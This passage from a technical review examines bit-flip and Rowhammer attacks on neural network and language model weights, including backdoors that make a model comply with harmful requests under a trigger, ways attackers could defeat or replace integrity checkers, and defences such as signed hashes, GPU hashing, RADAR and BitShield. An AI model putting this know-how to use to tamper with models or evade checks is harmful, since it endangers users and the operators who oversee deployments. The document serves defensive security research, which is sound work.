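*TFL* describes the effect on unrelated questions as minor or almost absent, but its results don't establish this because they omit the untampered models' scores. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 81% on arithmetic and 48% on trivia. A copy damaged by a different attack with 50 flips scored 68% on trivia, so *TFL*'s attack may well have lowered the trivia score by 20 points or more. The comparison may not be exact, since some figures come from another group's paper, but a drop of that size would show up in a routine test.

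Other attacks aim for damage that is harder to recognise. SilentStriker, which *TFL* includes in its comparison, keeps the text fluent while making the answers wrong. A user who sees only one answer might not notice, but an operator who tests the model on questions with known answers would, because accuracy after 50 flips was at most 13% on every test. PrisonBreak reports that fewer than 25 flips can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted flips to systems in which a language model carries out tasks in several stages, and describes itself as the first study to do so.

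None of these experiments shows a reliable backdoor in a large deployed language model. *TFL* changes the answers to specified questions, but it has no trigger. To match the one-flip backdoors in image classifiers, an attack on a language model would need a near-perfect success rate and almost no loss of clean accuracy across many kinds of text. I see no obvious reason why such an attack should be impossible, but successful attempts to break a model are only weak evidence that it is possible, because they don't require control over what the damaged model produces.

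Most of the language-model results are also software simulations, including the super-weight experiments and the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who explicitly leave physical flips out of scope. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite a physical attack that used faults in GPU memory to weaken a language model's refusals. Yan and colleagues report physical flips against a model with 1.5 billion weights, with the inconsistencies already described.

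*TFL* used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and also tested a separate 8 GB module. Its smallest models need about 16 GB in BF16, so neither the computer's memory nor the module could have held a whole model. The hardware tests support the claim that suitable bits can flip, but the reported changes in the models' answers are best treated as simulated.

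## How a change reaches the weights in practice

In a simulation, a researcher can change any bit of any weight. On a real machine, the operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory, so an attacker has to get around that protection through privileged software, a programming error, or a physical fault in the memory chips.

### What the attacker must already have

Privileged software is the simplest route because it can write any value to any weight, and it is the route Costales and colleagues assumed. Getting administrator rights on the host is the hard part, since it requires an insider, a stolen password or an earlier successful attack.

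A memory-safety fault is a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not. If the serving software has such a bug, an attacker may be able to exploit it just by sending requests. If the bug is in GPU code or the GPU's driver, the attacker normally has to run a program on that GPU first. What the attacker can write depends on the bug, and ranges from a few bytes in one place to any value anywhere.

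Rowhammer requires neither administrator rights nor a software bug. The attacker runs an ordinary program on a machine where the model occupies the same memory chips. Published attacks on models usually also assume that the attacker knows the weights and has mapped the chips' weak cells in advance. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) took about five hours to map each of a memory module's 16 banks, or sections, which is about 80 hours in total. But a partial map can be enough. Tol and colleagues found suitable cells for their attack after mapping only 128 MB, which took 94 minutes.

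### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Each cell of main memory stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it changes the voltage on the wire that runs along it, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

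Newer chips pack their cells more tightly, which makes the fault easier to cause. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers responded by adding circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

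### The bits an attacker wants and the bits a chip can flip

Roy and colleagues take their figure of 0.05% vulnerable cells from Tol and colleagues, but Tol and colleagues measured 0.036%, or 381,962 weak cells in 128 MB. Neither figure applies to memory in general. Yao and colleagues found roughly 600,000 weak cells in 4 GB, only about 0.002% of the total, in a module they describe as highly vulnerable.

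The operating system handles memory in pages, usually of 4 KB (32,768 bits). An attacker can influence which physical page holds which part of a model, to line up a chosen bit with a weak cell. This works well for one bit per page. Tol and colleagues calculated that 128 MB of memory would almost certainly contain a page with a weak cell in any one chosen position, but had only a 3% chance of containing a page with weak cells in two chosen positions. The 3% figure is probably too high, because they assumed 34 weak cells per page, while their own total averages about 12 per page, which would reduce the chance to about 0.4%.

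Many backdoor attacks change only the last layer, which in a small network may fit on a single memory page. Tol and colleagues tested how much of such an attack would remain if the attacker could make only the bit flips possible in their memory. The table shows the results for an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Flips planned | Success rate as planned | Flips possible | Success rate on that memory |
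|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 2,238 | 97.10% | 1 | 2.90% |
| *TBT* | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% |
| Tol and colleagues, one weight per page | 22 | 99.55% | 5 | 14.40% |
| Tol and colleagues, one bit per page | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 92.67% |

They solved this by spreading the changes over the whole network and allowing one flipped bit per page. They expected a clean accuracy of 91.24%, but it was 89.04% in real memory, compared with 91.78% before the attack. The shortfall presumably comes from collateral flips, because hammering a page also flipped about four bits they had not chosen. The paper describes the effect of these extra flips as very limited, and its introduction presents the planned figures as the hardware result.

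### Breaking a model on real memory

DeepHammer adapts progressive bit search to real memory and aims only to ruin accuracy. On a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, Yao and colleagues attacked 12 combinations of 8-bit model and dataset, and reduced accuracy in each to about the level of random guessing by flipping 2 to 24 bits. MobileNet-V2's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.01% to 0.19% after two flips, and ResNet-50's fell from 75.56% to 0.17% after 23. Once the map of flippable bits was ready, each attack took less than ten minutes.

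Collateral flips also weakened this attack, so Yao and colleagues filled the neighbouring memory with data chosen to keep the other weak cells from flipping. To test how much the attack depends on having many weak cells, they ran the search using only a random 0.1% of them. The attack still reduced two of four CIFAR-10 models to chance accuracy, but VGG-16 stayed slightly above chance and ResNet-20 withstood it. ResNet-20 is very small and occupies few pages, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to match bits to weak cells.

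### Backdoors that include the unwanted flips

In ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues include the collateral flips in their search. The search pairs a page of the model with a page of weak memory, applies every flip that this memory would produce, and measures the effect on the model. It keeps the pairing if the backdoor gets stronger and clean accuracy stays above a set limit. They use gradients only to shortlist pairings to test.

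Roy and colleagues tested the ROBBIN attack on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. The share of pages with at least one repeatable bit flip was 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9%, but ROBBIN's success rate was about 90% on all three modules. When they ran Tol and colleagues' attack on the same modules, it succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on ResNet-20 and only about 63% on VGG-16.

The comparison with OneFlip matters more to a defender, because in software that single-flip attack barely lowers clean accuracy. On the second and third modules, however, ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell from 90.21% to 77.7% and 64.2%, because hammering for the target bit also flipped others, some of them in exponents. VGG-16's clean accuracy was even lower, at 52.5% on the second module. An operator would notice losses of that size immediately. Roy and colleagues were testing a rival method with their own hammering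 technique, and a more precise one might flip fewer unintended bits. Still, a backdoor that barely lowers clean accuracy seems to depend on unusually favourable memory.

The flips also account for only part of ROBBIN's own success rates. Its trigger is a 10 × 10 patch that covers about a tenth of the image, and the patch alone fools the untampered ResNet-20 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the floating-point version.

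Those two figures come from a test of a defence in which the operator maps the memory first and never puts weights on a weak page. On the second module, this restored clean accuracy to 91% and left the attacker with only the effect of the patch. The defence requires the operator to control where the weights go. On the worst module, 61% of pages would be unavailable for weights, although they could presumably hold other data. Roy and colleagues haven't tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

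### Memory shared by a processor and its graphics unit

Hammering the main memory can't change the copy of the weights on a separate graphics card. But in many laptops and small devices, the graphics unit is built into the processor and shares its memory. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) show in *BridgeHammer* that a program on the processor can flip bits in weights that the graphics unit then uses. They ran the attack against CIFAR-10 models on an Intel Core i7-8700 with 8 GB of DDR4 memory, using ROBBIN's method to design the backdoors.

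The next table puts some of these results beside the earlier ones. The flip counts for the last two studies include collateral flips.

| Study | Model | Flips | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10 | 91.78%, 89.04% | 92.67% |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-50, 8-bit, ImageNet | 1,475 | 76.13%, 68.94% | 96.20% |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 to 86 | 90.73%, 85.4% on average | about 90% |
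| Roy and colleagues | VGG-16, 8-bit | 201 to 434 | 93.56%, 91.4% on average | above 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5%, 82.8% | 89.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0%, 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, FP32 | 1,701 | 96.1%, 85.1% | 88.7% |

Across BridgeHammer's six configurations, the success rate averaged 88.9% and clean accuracy averaged 86.3%, about six points lower than before the attack. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost only half a point, which a routine test could miss. In most other configurations, an operator who knew the model's normal accuracy would notice the drop.

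BridgeHammer also requires the attacker to pause the victim's program twice while it loads the model, once to move the weights onto weak pages and once to hammer them. Operating systems normally let one program pause another only if both belong to the same user or the first has administrator rights. An attacker in either position could probably interfere with the model in simpler ways. Wang and colleagues found that hashing the weights after loading, just before the first inference, detects the change.

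### Flipping bits in a graphics card's own memory

Most large models run on separate graphics cards, and nobody had shown Rowhammer bit flips in such a card's memory until GPUHammer in 2025. GPUHammer produced eight flips across four banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card has at least 192 banks, so the eight flips come from a small sample of its memory.

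Lin and colleagues used four of the flips against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the four landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, and each cut the accuracy of every model to 0.12% or less. ResNet-50 fell from about 80% to about 0.1% after one flip. The other two landed on fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which shifted the model so that the flip hit a different weight. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the original accuracy on average. None of the eight bit flips fell on the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the attack did little damage to FP32 models. Lin and colleagues didn't try to implant a backdoor, which would be much harder with so few flips available.

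In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker and the victim take turns running programs on the same graphics card, with its error-correcting codes turned off. They report that turning the codes on would correct all the flips they saw, but would slow the card and reduce its usable memory. NVIDIA's system for dividing a card between customers gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode gives the whole card to one customer. Lin and colleagues expect either arrangement to stop the attack, because the attacker's data and the model could not share a memory bank.

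### From a few flips to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, flip bits in the card's page tables rather than in the weights. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, so a flipped bit can make one of the attacker's addresses point to someone else's memory. GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory one level above. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, and that an attacker who corrupts the tables can read and write all of the card's memory.

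GeForge can go on to take over the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a demonstration on the RTX 3060 in which the attacker ends up running commands as administrator. GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach the host's memory only if the machine's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can use, is off. GPUBreach, which also starts with a physical fault, works with the IOMMU on. In The Hacker News (2026), Gururaj Saileshwar, one of GPUBreach's developers, says that an unprivileged program can first gain access to all of the card's memory and then exploit memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to control the host.

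An attacker who flips a suitable bit in a page table can then use ordinary writes to set any weight to any value. Someone protecting a model therefore mostly can't count on the attacker being unable to flip the bits they want to change. The writes cause no collateral flips in the model, and error-correcting codes can help only by correcting the page-table flip.

### Which memories have resisted

Researchers have flipped bits in DDR3, DDR4 and some DDR5 main memory, and in the low-power memory used in phones. The evidence for graphics cards is much more limited. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* names the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3060 as the only cards known to be vulnerable, and says cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory seem to be safe.

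Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre card with stacked memory called HBM2e. They couldn't establish why. The RTX 3080's chips may be less prone to flips, and the A100 may have a better internal defence or may correct single flips before they become visible. Other researchers have used special test equipment to flip bits in HBM2, an older version of stacked memory, so stacked memory isn't immune. The H100 and the RTX 5090 correct single flips inside the memory chip, though several flips close together might get through. Testing is expensive because the memory is soldered to the card, and "no flips found" often means that one set of attempts produced no flips on one or two cards.

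### Real cases and easier targets

The researchers ran all these attacks on their own equipment, and none of the studies reports a confirmed case of tampering with a deployed model's weights in memory. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6*, which summarises a post by the security company Kaspersky, says there are no known exploits in the wild for the three 2026 attacks.

The lack of reported cases is some evidence against frequent sabotage but very little against rare backdoors. Operators would notice if criminals were regularly ruining models this way, although they might blame faulty hardware and restart the machine. A backdoor could go unnoticed until a restart removed it.

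Another possible objection is that an attacker with this much access has more useful things to do than change weights. Someone with administrator rights can steal customers' data, replace the model file or change the program that reports the model's answers. Earlier researchers also used Rowhammer for other purposes, such as recovering secret keys and taking over phones. The 2026 attacks strengthen this objection because flipping bits in a page table is far more useful to an attacker than flipping bits in a weight.

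Changing the weights in memory leaves the files and the code intact, which Tol and colleagues argue makes the tampering harder to detect. This helps the attacker if the operator checks only files and code, but it makes almost no difference if the operator also checks the weights in memory. An attacker who wants a lasting effect also has to repeat the attack after each restart.

The objection is convincing if the attacker already controls the host. It is less convincing if the attacker is a customer who shares a graphics card with the victim and has no access to the victim's files or code, because the weights may be the most valuable thing that customer can reach. Yao and colleagues consider a similar attacker and assume that the operating system protects its own page tables.

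Programs can also read altered weights from a file that is intact on disk. Tol and colleagues flipped bits in the copy of the weight file that the operating system keeps in memory to speed up later reads. The system doesn't detect the change, so it never writes it to disk, but it gives the altered copy to any program that opens the file. Restarting only the model could therefore load the tampered weights again. A check that reads the file in the ordinary way would also read the altered copy and raise an alarm, even though the file on disk is correct.

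## Hashes and signatures of the whole model

A single flipped bit can implant a backdoor that an accuracy test misses, but it also changes the model's cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte value. Anyone can compute the hash, but finding different data with the same hash is computationally infeasible. An operator who knows the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the data, no matter which bits the attacker chose.

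### Signing a list of files

A hash doesn't show who published it. An attacker who replaces a model file on a download site may also be able to replace the hash next to it. Publishers solve this with a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

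The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model takes as input. The software writes a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, then signs the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the list and the signature go into one separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to modify the model.

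Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the list. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed hashes, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's software package. Without the signature check, the files might match a list that the attacker wrote.

Signing the whole list also prevents an attacker from combining files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer. An attacker can still substitute a complete older release, whose signature remains valid, so the operator also has to record which release it approved.

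The user has to specify whose signature to accept, since an attacker can sign a model too. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of its Granite language models to check for a particular IBM identity.

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the files contain exactly the bytes that the named signer approved, as long as the private key is still secret and the checking software works properly. Maruseac and colleagues describe a model that passes as "untampered and authentic", which is slightly too strong because someone could have tampered with it before the publisher signed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), more carefully treats the hash as a claim by a particular party and leaves users to decide which parties they trust.

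A recent backdoor attack shows how useful the check can be. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that looks up some of its learned values in a large table. They changed only six arrays that control how the model uses those values, which make up 0.019% of its parameters. The altered models complied with 47.8% of harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another when the trigger was present, and with less than 1% in both when it was absent.

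Fogel and colleagues also built a verifier that checks a signed list of hashes before the model loads. It accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and identified the six changed arrays. A check of the lookup table alone would have missed the attack, because none of the table's 51 billion values had changed.

They point out that their verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, or one from a compromised signing or build system. It also can't detect changes made in memory after the check, which is when every attack on a running model happens.

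### Finding the right hash for the loaded copy

A hash check cannot detect changes made after it ends. If one program hashes a file and another then opens it to load the model, an attacker could change the file in between. A loader can avoid this by hashing the same bytes it is about to use. Gan and Ghodsi's (2025) system, *Sentry*, hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. They consider only tampering before that point, but an operator could repeat the hash while the model is running.

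A repeated check needs a reference value, and the hash of the file is often the wrong one. Converting the weight 0.15625 from FP32 to BF16 or an 8-bit integer can preserve its value exactly, but it changes the bytes and therefore the hash. Many operators also merge an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task, into the model. If *W* is an array of original weights and *A* is the adapter's contribution, the GPU holds *W* + *A*, whose hash matches neither the original file's hash nor the adapter file's.

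Gan and Ghodsi explain that PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, keeps each layer's weights together but may scatter the layers across GPU memory. The checker therefore has to read the layers in a fixed order. If several GPUs each hold part of the model, the operator needs a reference for each part, and new references whenever the division changes.

The operator therefore has to compute the reference after all of these steps. The simplest method is to hash the loaded copy just before the model starts running, but the reference would then include any tampering during loading, such as BridgeHammer's bit flips. Hashing the loaded weights detects such an attack only if the reference came from a different copy.

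A safer method is to convert the signed files again on a separate machine and hash the result. This works only if both machines produce identical bytes, so the operator may have to use the same software versions and settings on both.

Legitimate updates also change the hash. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note that a model needs a new hash and signature each time it is fine-tuned, quantised or pruned, and that one operator may need to verify dozens of versions a day. Fogel and colleagues describe systems that refresh their lookup tables automatically. If such a system changes the weights without renewing the reference hash, the next check raises a false alarm, and staff who see a false alarm after every update will probably start to ignore the alarms.

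A separate release system could sign each new reference with a key that the serving machine doesn't have. Letting the serving machine write its own new reference would also avoid false alarms, but an attacker who controlled the machine could then approve any change.

### The cost of hashing 70 gigabytes

Gan and Ghodsi report that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model whose size they give as 8,623 MB, with the slowest hash function they tested. At that rate, about 0.33 GB per second, hashing a model with 35 billion two-byte weights (70 GB) would take three and a half minutes. SHA-256 should be faster because modern processors have special instructions for it.

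A GPU can be much faster, but ordinary hashing doesn't suit it, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi use a Merkle tree instead. They divide the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash each block independently, then hash the results in pairs until one value is left. The final value differs from the ordinary hash of the file, so the publisher has to sign it separately.

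On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, their best version hashed GPT2-XL up to 269 times faster than the CPU did. This speedup and the 26 seconds probably refer to the same hash function, in which case the GPU hashed about 89 GB per second. The theoretical limit is the card's memory bandwidth of 768 GB per second, since a full hash has to read every weight once.

| Method | Speed | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
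| Processor, slowest hash function tested by Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 GB/s | 211 seconds |
| Processor, SHA-256, implied by an estimate from Spoczynski and Melara | 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s | 25 to 50 seconds |
| GPU, inferred from Gan and Ghodsi's measurements | about 89 GB/s | 0.8 seconds |
| GPU, limit set by a bandwidth of 768 GB/s | 768 GB/s | 0.09 seconds |

The last two times are for a GPU that could hold the whole model, but an A6000 has only 48 GB of memory. Two A6000s working in parallel would each hash half of the model in half the time. At 0.8 seconds per check, a full hash every minute would use about 1.3% of the GPU's time. That seems acceptable for many services, although a 0.8-second pause could annoy users waiting for an answer. Checking the weights a part at a time would spread out the delay.

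One version of Sentry first copies all the layers into a single block, which doubles the memory the model needs. Another version hashes the layers in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. At the same ratio, a 70 GB model would need about 440 MB extra.

A Merkle tree reduces the hashing needed after a legitimate update, because changing one block affects only the hashes between that block and the top of the tree. In a 70 GB model with about 8.5 million blocks, changing one block requires about 25 new hashes. A check for tampering still has to hash every block, because the defender doesn't know which one an attacker has changed.

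### What the Intel proposal shows

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose running the integrity check on the same GPU as the model. They list faster hashing on the GPU and integration with PyTorch as available now. Hardware attestation and a check that attackers can't tamper with depend on TDX Connect, a future Intel technology that would extend a protected virtual machine to include the GPU.

The paper claims that its software cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but its text gives no timed results. Its figures for processors are estimates, and they don't quite agree. It suggests that hashing 100 GB with SHA-256 can take several minutes, but elsewhere it estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

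The paper also claims that a GPU can verify each gigabyte in less than a millisecond. This would require more than 1,000 GB per second, about eleven times the speed inferred from Sentry. Some newer GPUs can read memory that fast, but they may not be able to hash it that fast, because hashing also takes a lot of arithmetic. For now, Sentry's measurements are the better guide to verification speed.

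The sample code for loading a model has a more basic problem, because it reads the file once to hash it, then opens the file again to load the model into main memory. This leaves the gap between check and use that the proposal is meant to close. For models too large for one GPU, the paper suggests loading, hashing and discarding one piece at a time. This would verify the stored file, but not the copy answering requests.

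### Keeping the reference and the checker out of reach

A hash check works only if the attacker can't change the reference value or the checking program. If the reference is an unsigned hash on the serving machine, an attacker with administrator rights can change the weights and replace the reference with the hash of the new weights, so every later check will pass.

Signing the reference prevents this forgery, because the attacker doesn't have the private key. But an attacker who controls the machine can replace the public key the checker uses, or replace the checker with a program that always reports a match.

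Moving the reference and the comparison to another machine protects both, but the second machine still needs a reading of the first one's memory. If the attacker controls the software that supplies this reading, it can return the correct hash whatever the GPU holds. The code that reads the weights therefore needs protection too. It could run in a software layer beneath the operating system, or on hardware that supports attestation, which proves which program produced the answer.

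An attacker who can only flip a few bits usually can't rewrite a separate checking program, so an ordinary checker on the same machine may be enough. But the page-table attacks of 2026 can use bit flips to take control of the whole machine, so an operator who shares hardware with strangers shouldn't rely on such a checker.

### Intact weights in an altered program

Even a perfect check of the weights doesn't guarantee correct answers, because an attacker can change the program that uses them. Developers sometimes compile a neural network into a standalone program that contains the weights and the instructions that use them. *BitShield*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), examines attacks that flip bits in those instructions.

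A test of every bit in the code of 13 compiled image classifiers found that, on average, 2.88% were critical, meaning that flipping any one of them reduced accuracy to random guessing. For about 80% of these bits, the flip made the model give the same answer for most images. Quantising the weights gave no clear protection, because the attack doesn't change them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports that its attack on compiled models needed 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights.

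A checker compiled into the same program is vulnerable too. Chen and colleagues show how one flipped bit can make a function end before it compares the checksums, in which case a stronger checksum would not help.

Their defence, BitShield, looks for unusual gradients while the model runs. For each input, it measures how far the model's output is from giving every class the same probability. It then calculates the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights in the last layer, and adds up the gradient's absolute values. The developer first records the minimum, average and maximum totals for the training images, then sets the alarm limits at

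lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average).

If the recorded totals were 2, 5 and 12, for example, an input with a total below 1.1 or above 14.1 would raise an alarm.

BitShield also makes this test depend on the program's code. It scrambles some of the numbers used in the test by combining them with a checksum of the correct code. The running program computes the checksum again and uses it to unscramble the numbers. If an attacker has changed the code, the checksum is wrong, the numbers stay scrambled and the test will probably raise an alarm. The program also compares checksums before each layer and stops if it finds a change.

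Chen and colleagues report that BitShield reduced the success rate of attacks on code from 100% to 0%, and of attacks on weights from 96.24% to 7.48%. It slowed the models by an average of 2.47%. The attackers in these tests knew how BitShield worked, which makes the results more convincing. But they could flip only the bits that Rowhammer could reach, and an attacker who can write freely to memory could replace the whole program, including the defence.

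The tests also counted an attack as successful only if accuracy fell by at least 3%, so they don't show whether BitShield can detect a backdoor that hardly affects ordinary images. Such a backdoor would probably leave the gradients for those images almost unchanged.

Other parts of the system need their own checks. An attacker who changes the tokenizer's table can make the model read different words from the ones the user typed. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier attacks that hid backdoors in a model's code, in adapters loaded separately, and in documents that a language model retrieves while answering. The OpenSSF format can include the tokenizer and other files in the signed list, but as with the weights, signing protects them only until they are loaded. Tokenizers and adapters are usually small, so checking their loaded copies in full should take little computation.

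Intermediate results are harder to check because they depend on the input, so they have no fixed reference value. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers have little reason to target them, since the model overwrites them each time it runs. This argument is good for image classifiers but weaker for language models, whose servers reuse cached results across requests. A server could hash each cache block when it is complete and check it again before reuse, but this would detect only changes made after the first hash.

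## Checksums and authentication codes while the model runs

A full cryptographic hash detects any change to the weights, but on a small device it takes too long to repeat before every answer. In their BridgeHammer tests, Wang and colleagues took 206 milliseconds to compute a SHA-256 hash of an 8-bit ResNet-50 of about 25 MB, so they computed it only once, after loading the model. Faster checks can run with every answer because they compute a much shorter value or skip most of the weights, but both shortcuts miss some changes.

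### Adding up the weights

The simplest check adds up a group of weights, stores the total, and compares it with a new total later. Suppose a group contains the 8-bit weights 20, −7, 35 and 12, which add up to 60. Flipping the top bit of 20 changes it to −108 and the total to −68, so the check detects the change. If the attacker also flips the top bit of −7, that weight becomes 121 and the total returns to 60. The check then passes with two badly wrong weights, because one flip subtracted 128 and the other added it.

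A single changed weight always changes its group's total, so changes can cancel out only when several fall in the same group. Random errors seldom cancel out, but an attacker who knows the groups can choose bit flips that do.

### RADAR's two-bit signatures

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) built a run-time defence on sums of this kind. They designed it to counter progressive bit search, after recording which bits that search flips. In 100 ten-flip attacks on each network, all 1,000 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in a ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Most flips hit weights between −32 and 32, which a top-bit flip turns into some of the largest magnitudes the format can hold.

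RADAR therefore keeps only two bits of each group's total *M*:

*S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2, and *S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. A total of 60 gives 0 for both bits, and −68 gives 1 for both. One top-bit flip always changes *S*_B, because it moves the total by 128. Two flips in the same direction move the total by 256, which changes only *S*_A, and four change neither bit.

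RADAR hides which flips cancel by using a secret 16-bit key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight. Suppose the key makes it subtract the second and fourth weights in the example. The total is then 20 + 7 + 35 − 12 = 50. After the two opposite flips it is −108 − 121 + 35 − 12 = −206, a change of 256, and *S*_A reveals the tampering. Some pairs of flips still cancel, however. With this key, flipping the top bits of 20 and 12 lowers both by 128 and leaves the total at 50. An attacker who doesn't know the key has roughly an even chance of escaping detection with any two top-bit flips in the same group.

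Li and colleagues consider the key's 65,536 possible values sufficient. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker willing to accept a 50% chance of success doesn't need the key, and a 16-bit key has to repeat within a group of 512 weights.

As another precaution, RADAR builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. With a spacing of eight, the first group might contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can be secret and can differ between layers, so the attacker can't easily tell which weights share a group, but regular spacing leaves far fewer possibilities to guess than a random shuffle would. Spreading the groups out also improves detection when the attacker isn't trying to evade the check. In ResNet-20, RADAR detected only about seven flips in ten with groups of 64 neighbouring weights, and more when the groups were spread out.

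In ResNet-18, with groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. Detecting one is enough to raise an alarm. In a test on a single layer of 512 weights with ten random top-bit flips, RADAR missed the attack about once in 100,000 attempts with groups of 32, and about once in a million with groups of 16. The test included only a million attempts, so the second rate is based on roughly one miss.

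### Repairing a model by deleting weights

When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero and continues running. This works because most weights are small, so zero is usually closer to the correct value than the flipped value is. The table shows accuracy after ten flips, using the spread-out groups.

| Network | Group size | Before the attack | After ten flips | After zeroing |
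|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract gives ResNet-18's recovered accuracy as above 69%, but the best result in the paper after ten flips is 66.33%. Even so, a moderately accurate model is much better than a ruined one while the operator reloads a clean copy.

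Zeroing could be dangerous in a language model. If a group contained a super weight, an attacker could ruin the model by flipping a bit in any weight of that group, because RADAR would zero the super weight along with the rest. Reloading the group from a clean copy would avoid this.

In a simulation of an eight-core processor, RADAR with spread-out groups added 5.27% to the running time of ResNet-20 and 1.83% to that of ResNet-18. The paper's headline figure of under 1% excludes the time added by spreading the groups. The signatures, which must stay in protected memory on the chip, take up 8.2 KB for ResNet-20 with groups of 8 weights and 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 with groups of 512. At the same ratio as ResNet-18, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need about 34 MB.

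Li and colleagues compared this with a cyclic redundancy check, a standard code that detects any one or two flipped bits in a group. For ResNet-18, the check added 9.7% to the running time and needed 36.4 KB. It takes more time and memory than RADAR, but it protects every bit of every weight, which RADAR doesn't.

Flipping the second-highest bit changes the total by 64, which alters the two-bit signature only about half the time. The chance halves with each lower bit, down to one in 128 for the lowest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. They propose storing a third bit of the total to detect flips of the second-highest bit.

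An attack that flips many bits is likely to raise an alarm even without the third bit. If 30 flips of the second-highest bit fall in different groups and each has an even chance of escaping detection, the chance that all of them escape is about one in a billion. But a backdoor that needs only one such flip would go unnoticed half the time.

Tol and colleagues argue that their backdoor attack could evade RADAR by not changing the top bits, though they didn't test this. They also estimate that covering all the bits would raise RADAR's time overhead for ResNet-20 to 40.11%, assuming that the overhead is proportional to the number of bits covered. That assumption looks wrong, because RADAR already adds up complete weights and then discards most of the total, so keeping more of it should require more storage but very little extra time.

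### HASHTAG's choice of layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) instead checks every bit, but only in a few layers. To choose the layers, it estimates how much the loss would change if a weight *p* became −*p*. The first-order estimate is −2*p* times the gradient *g*, and the weight's score is proportional to (*p* × *g*)². Each layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, calculated from 20 images per class.

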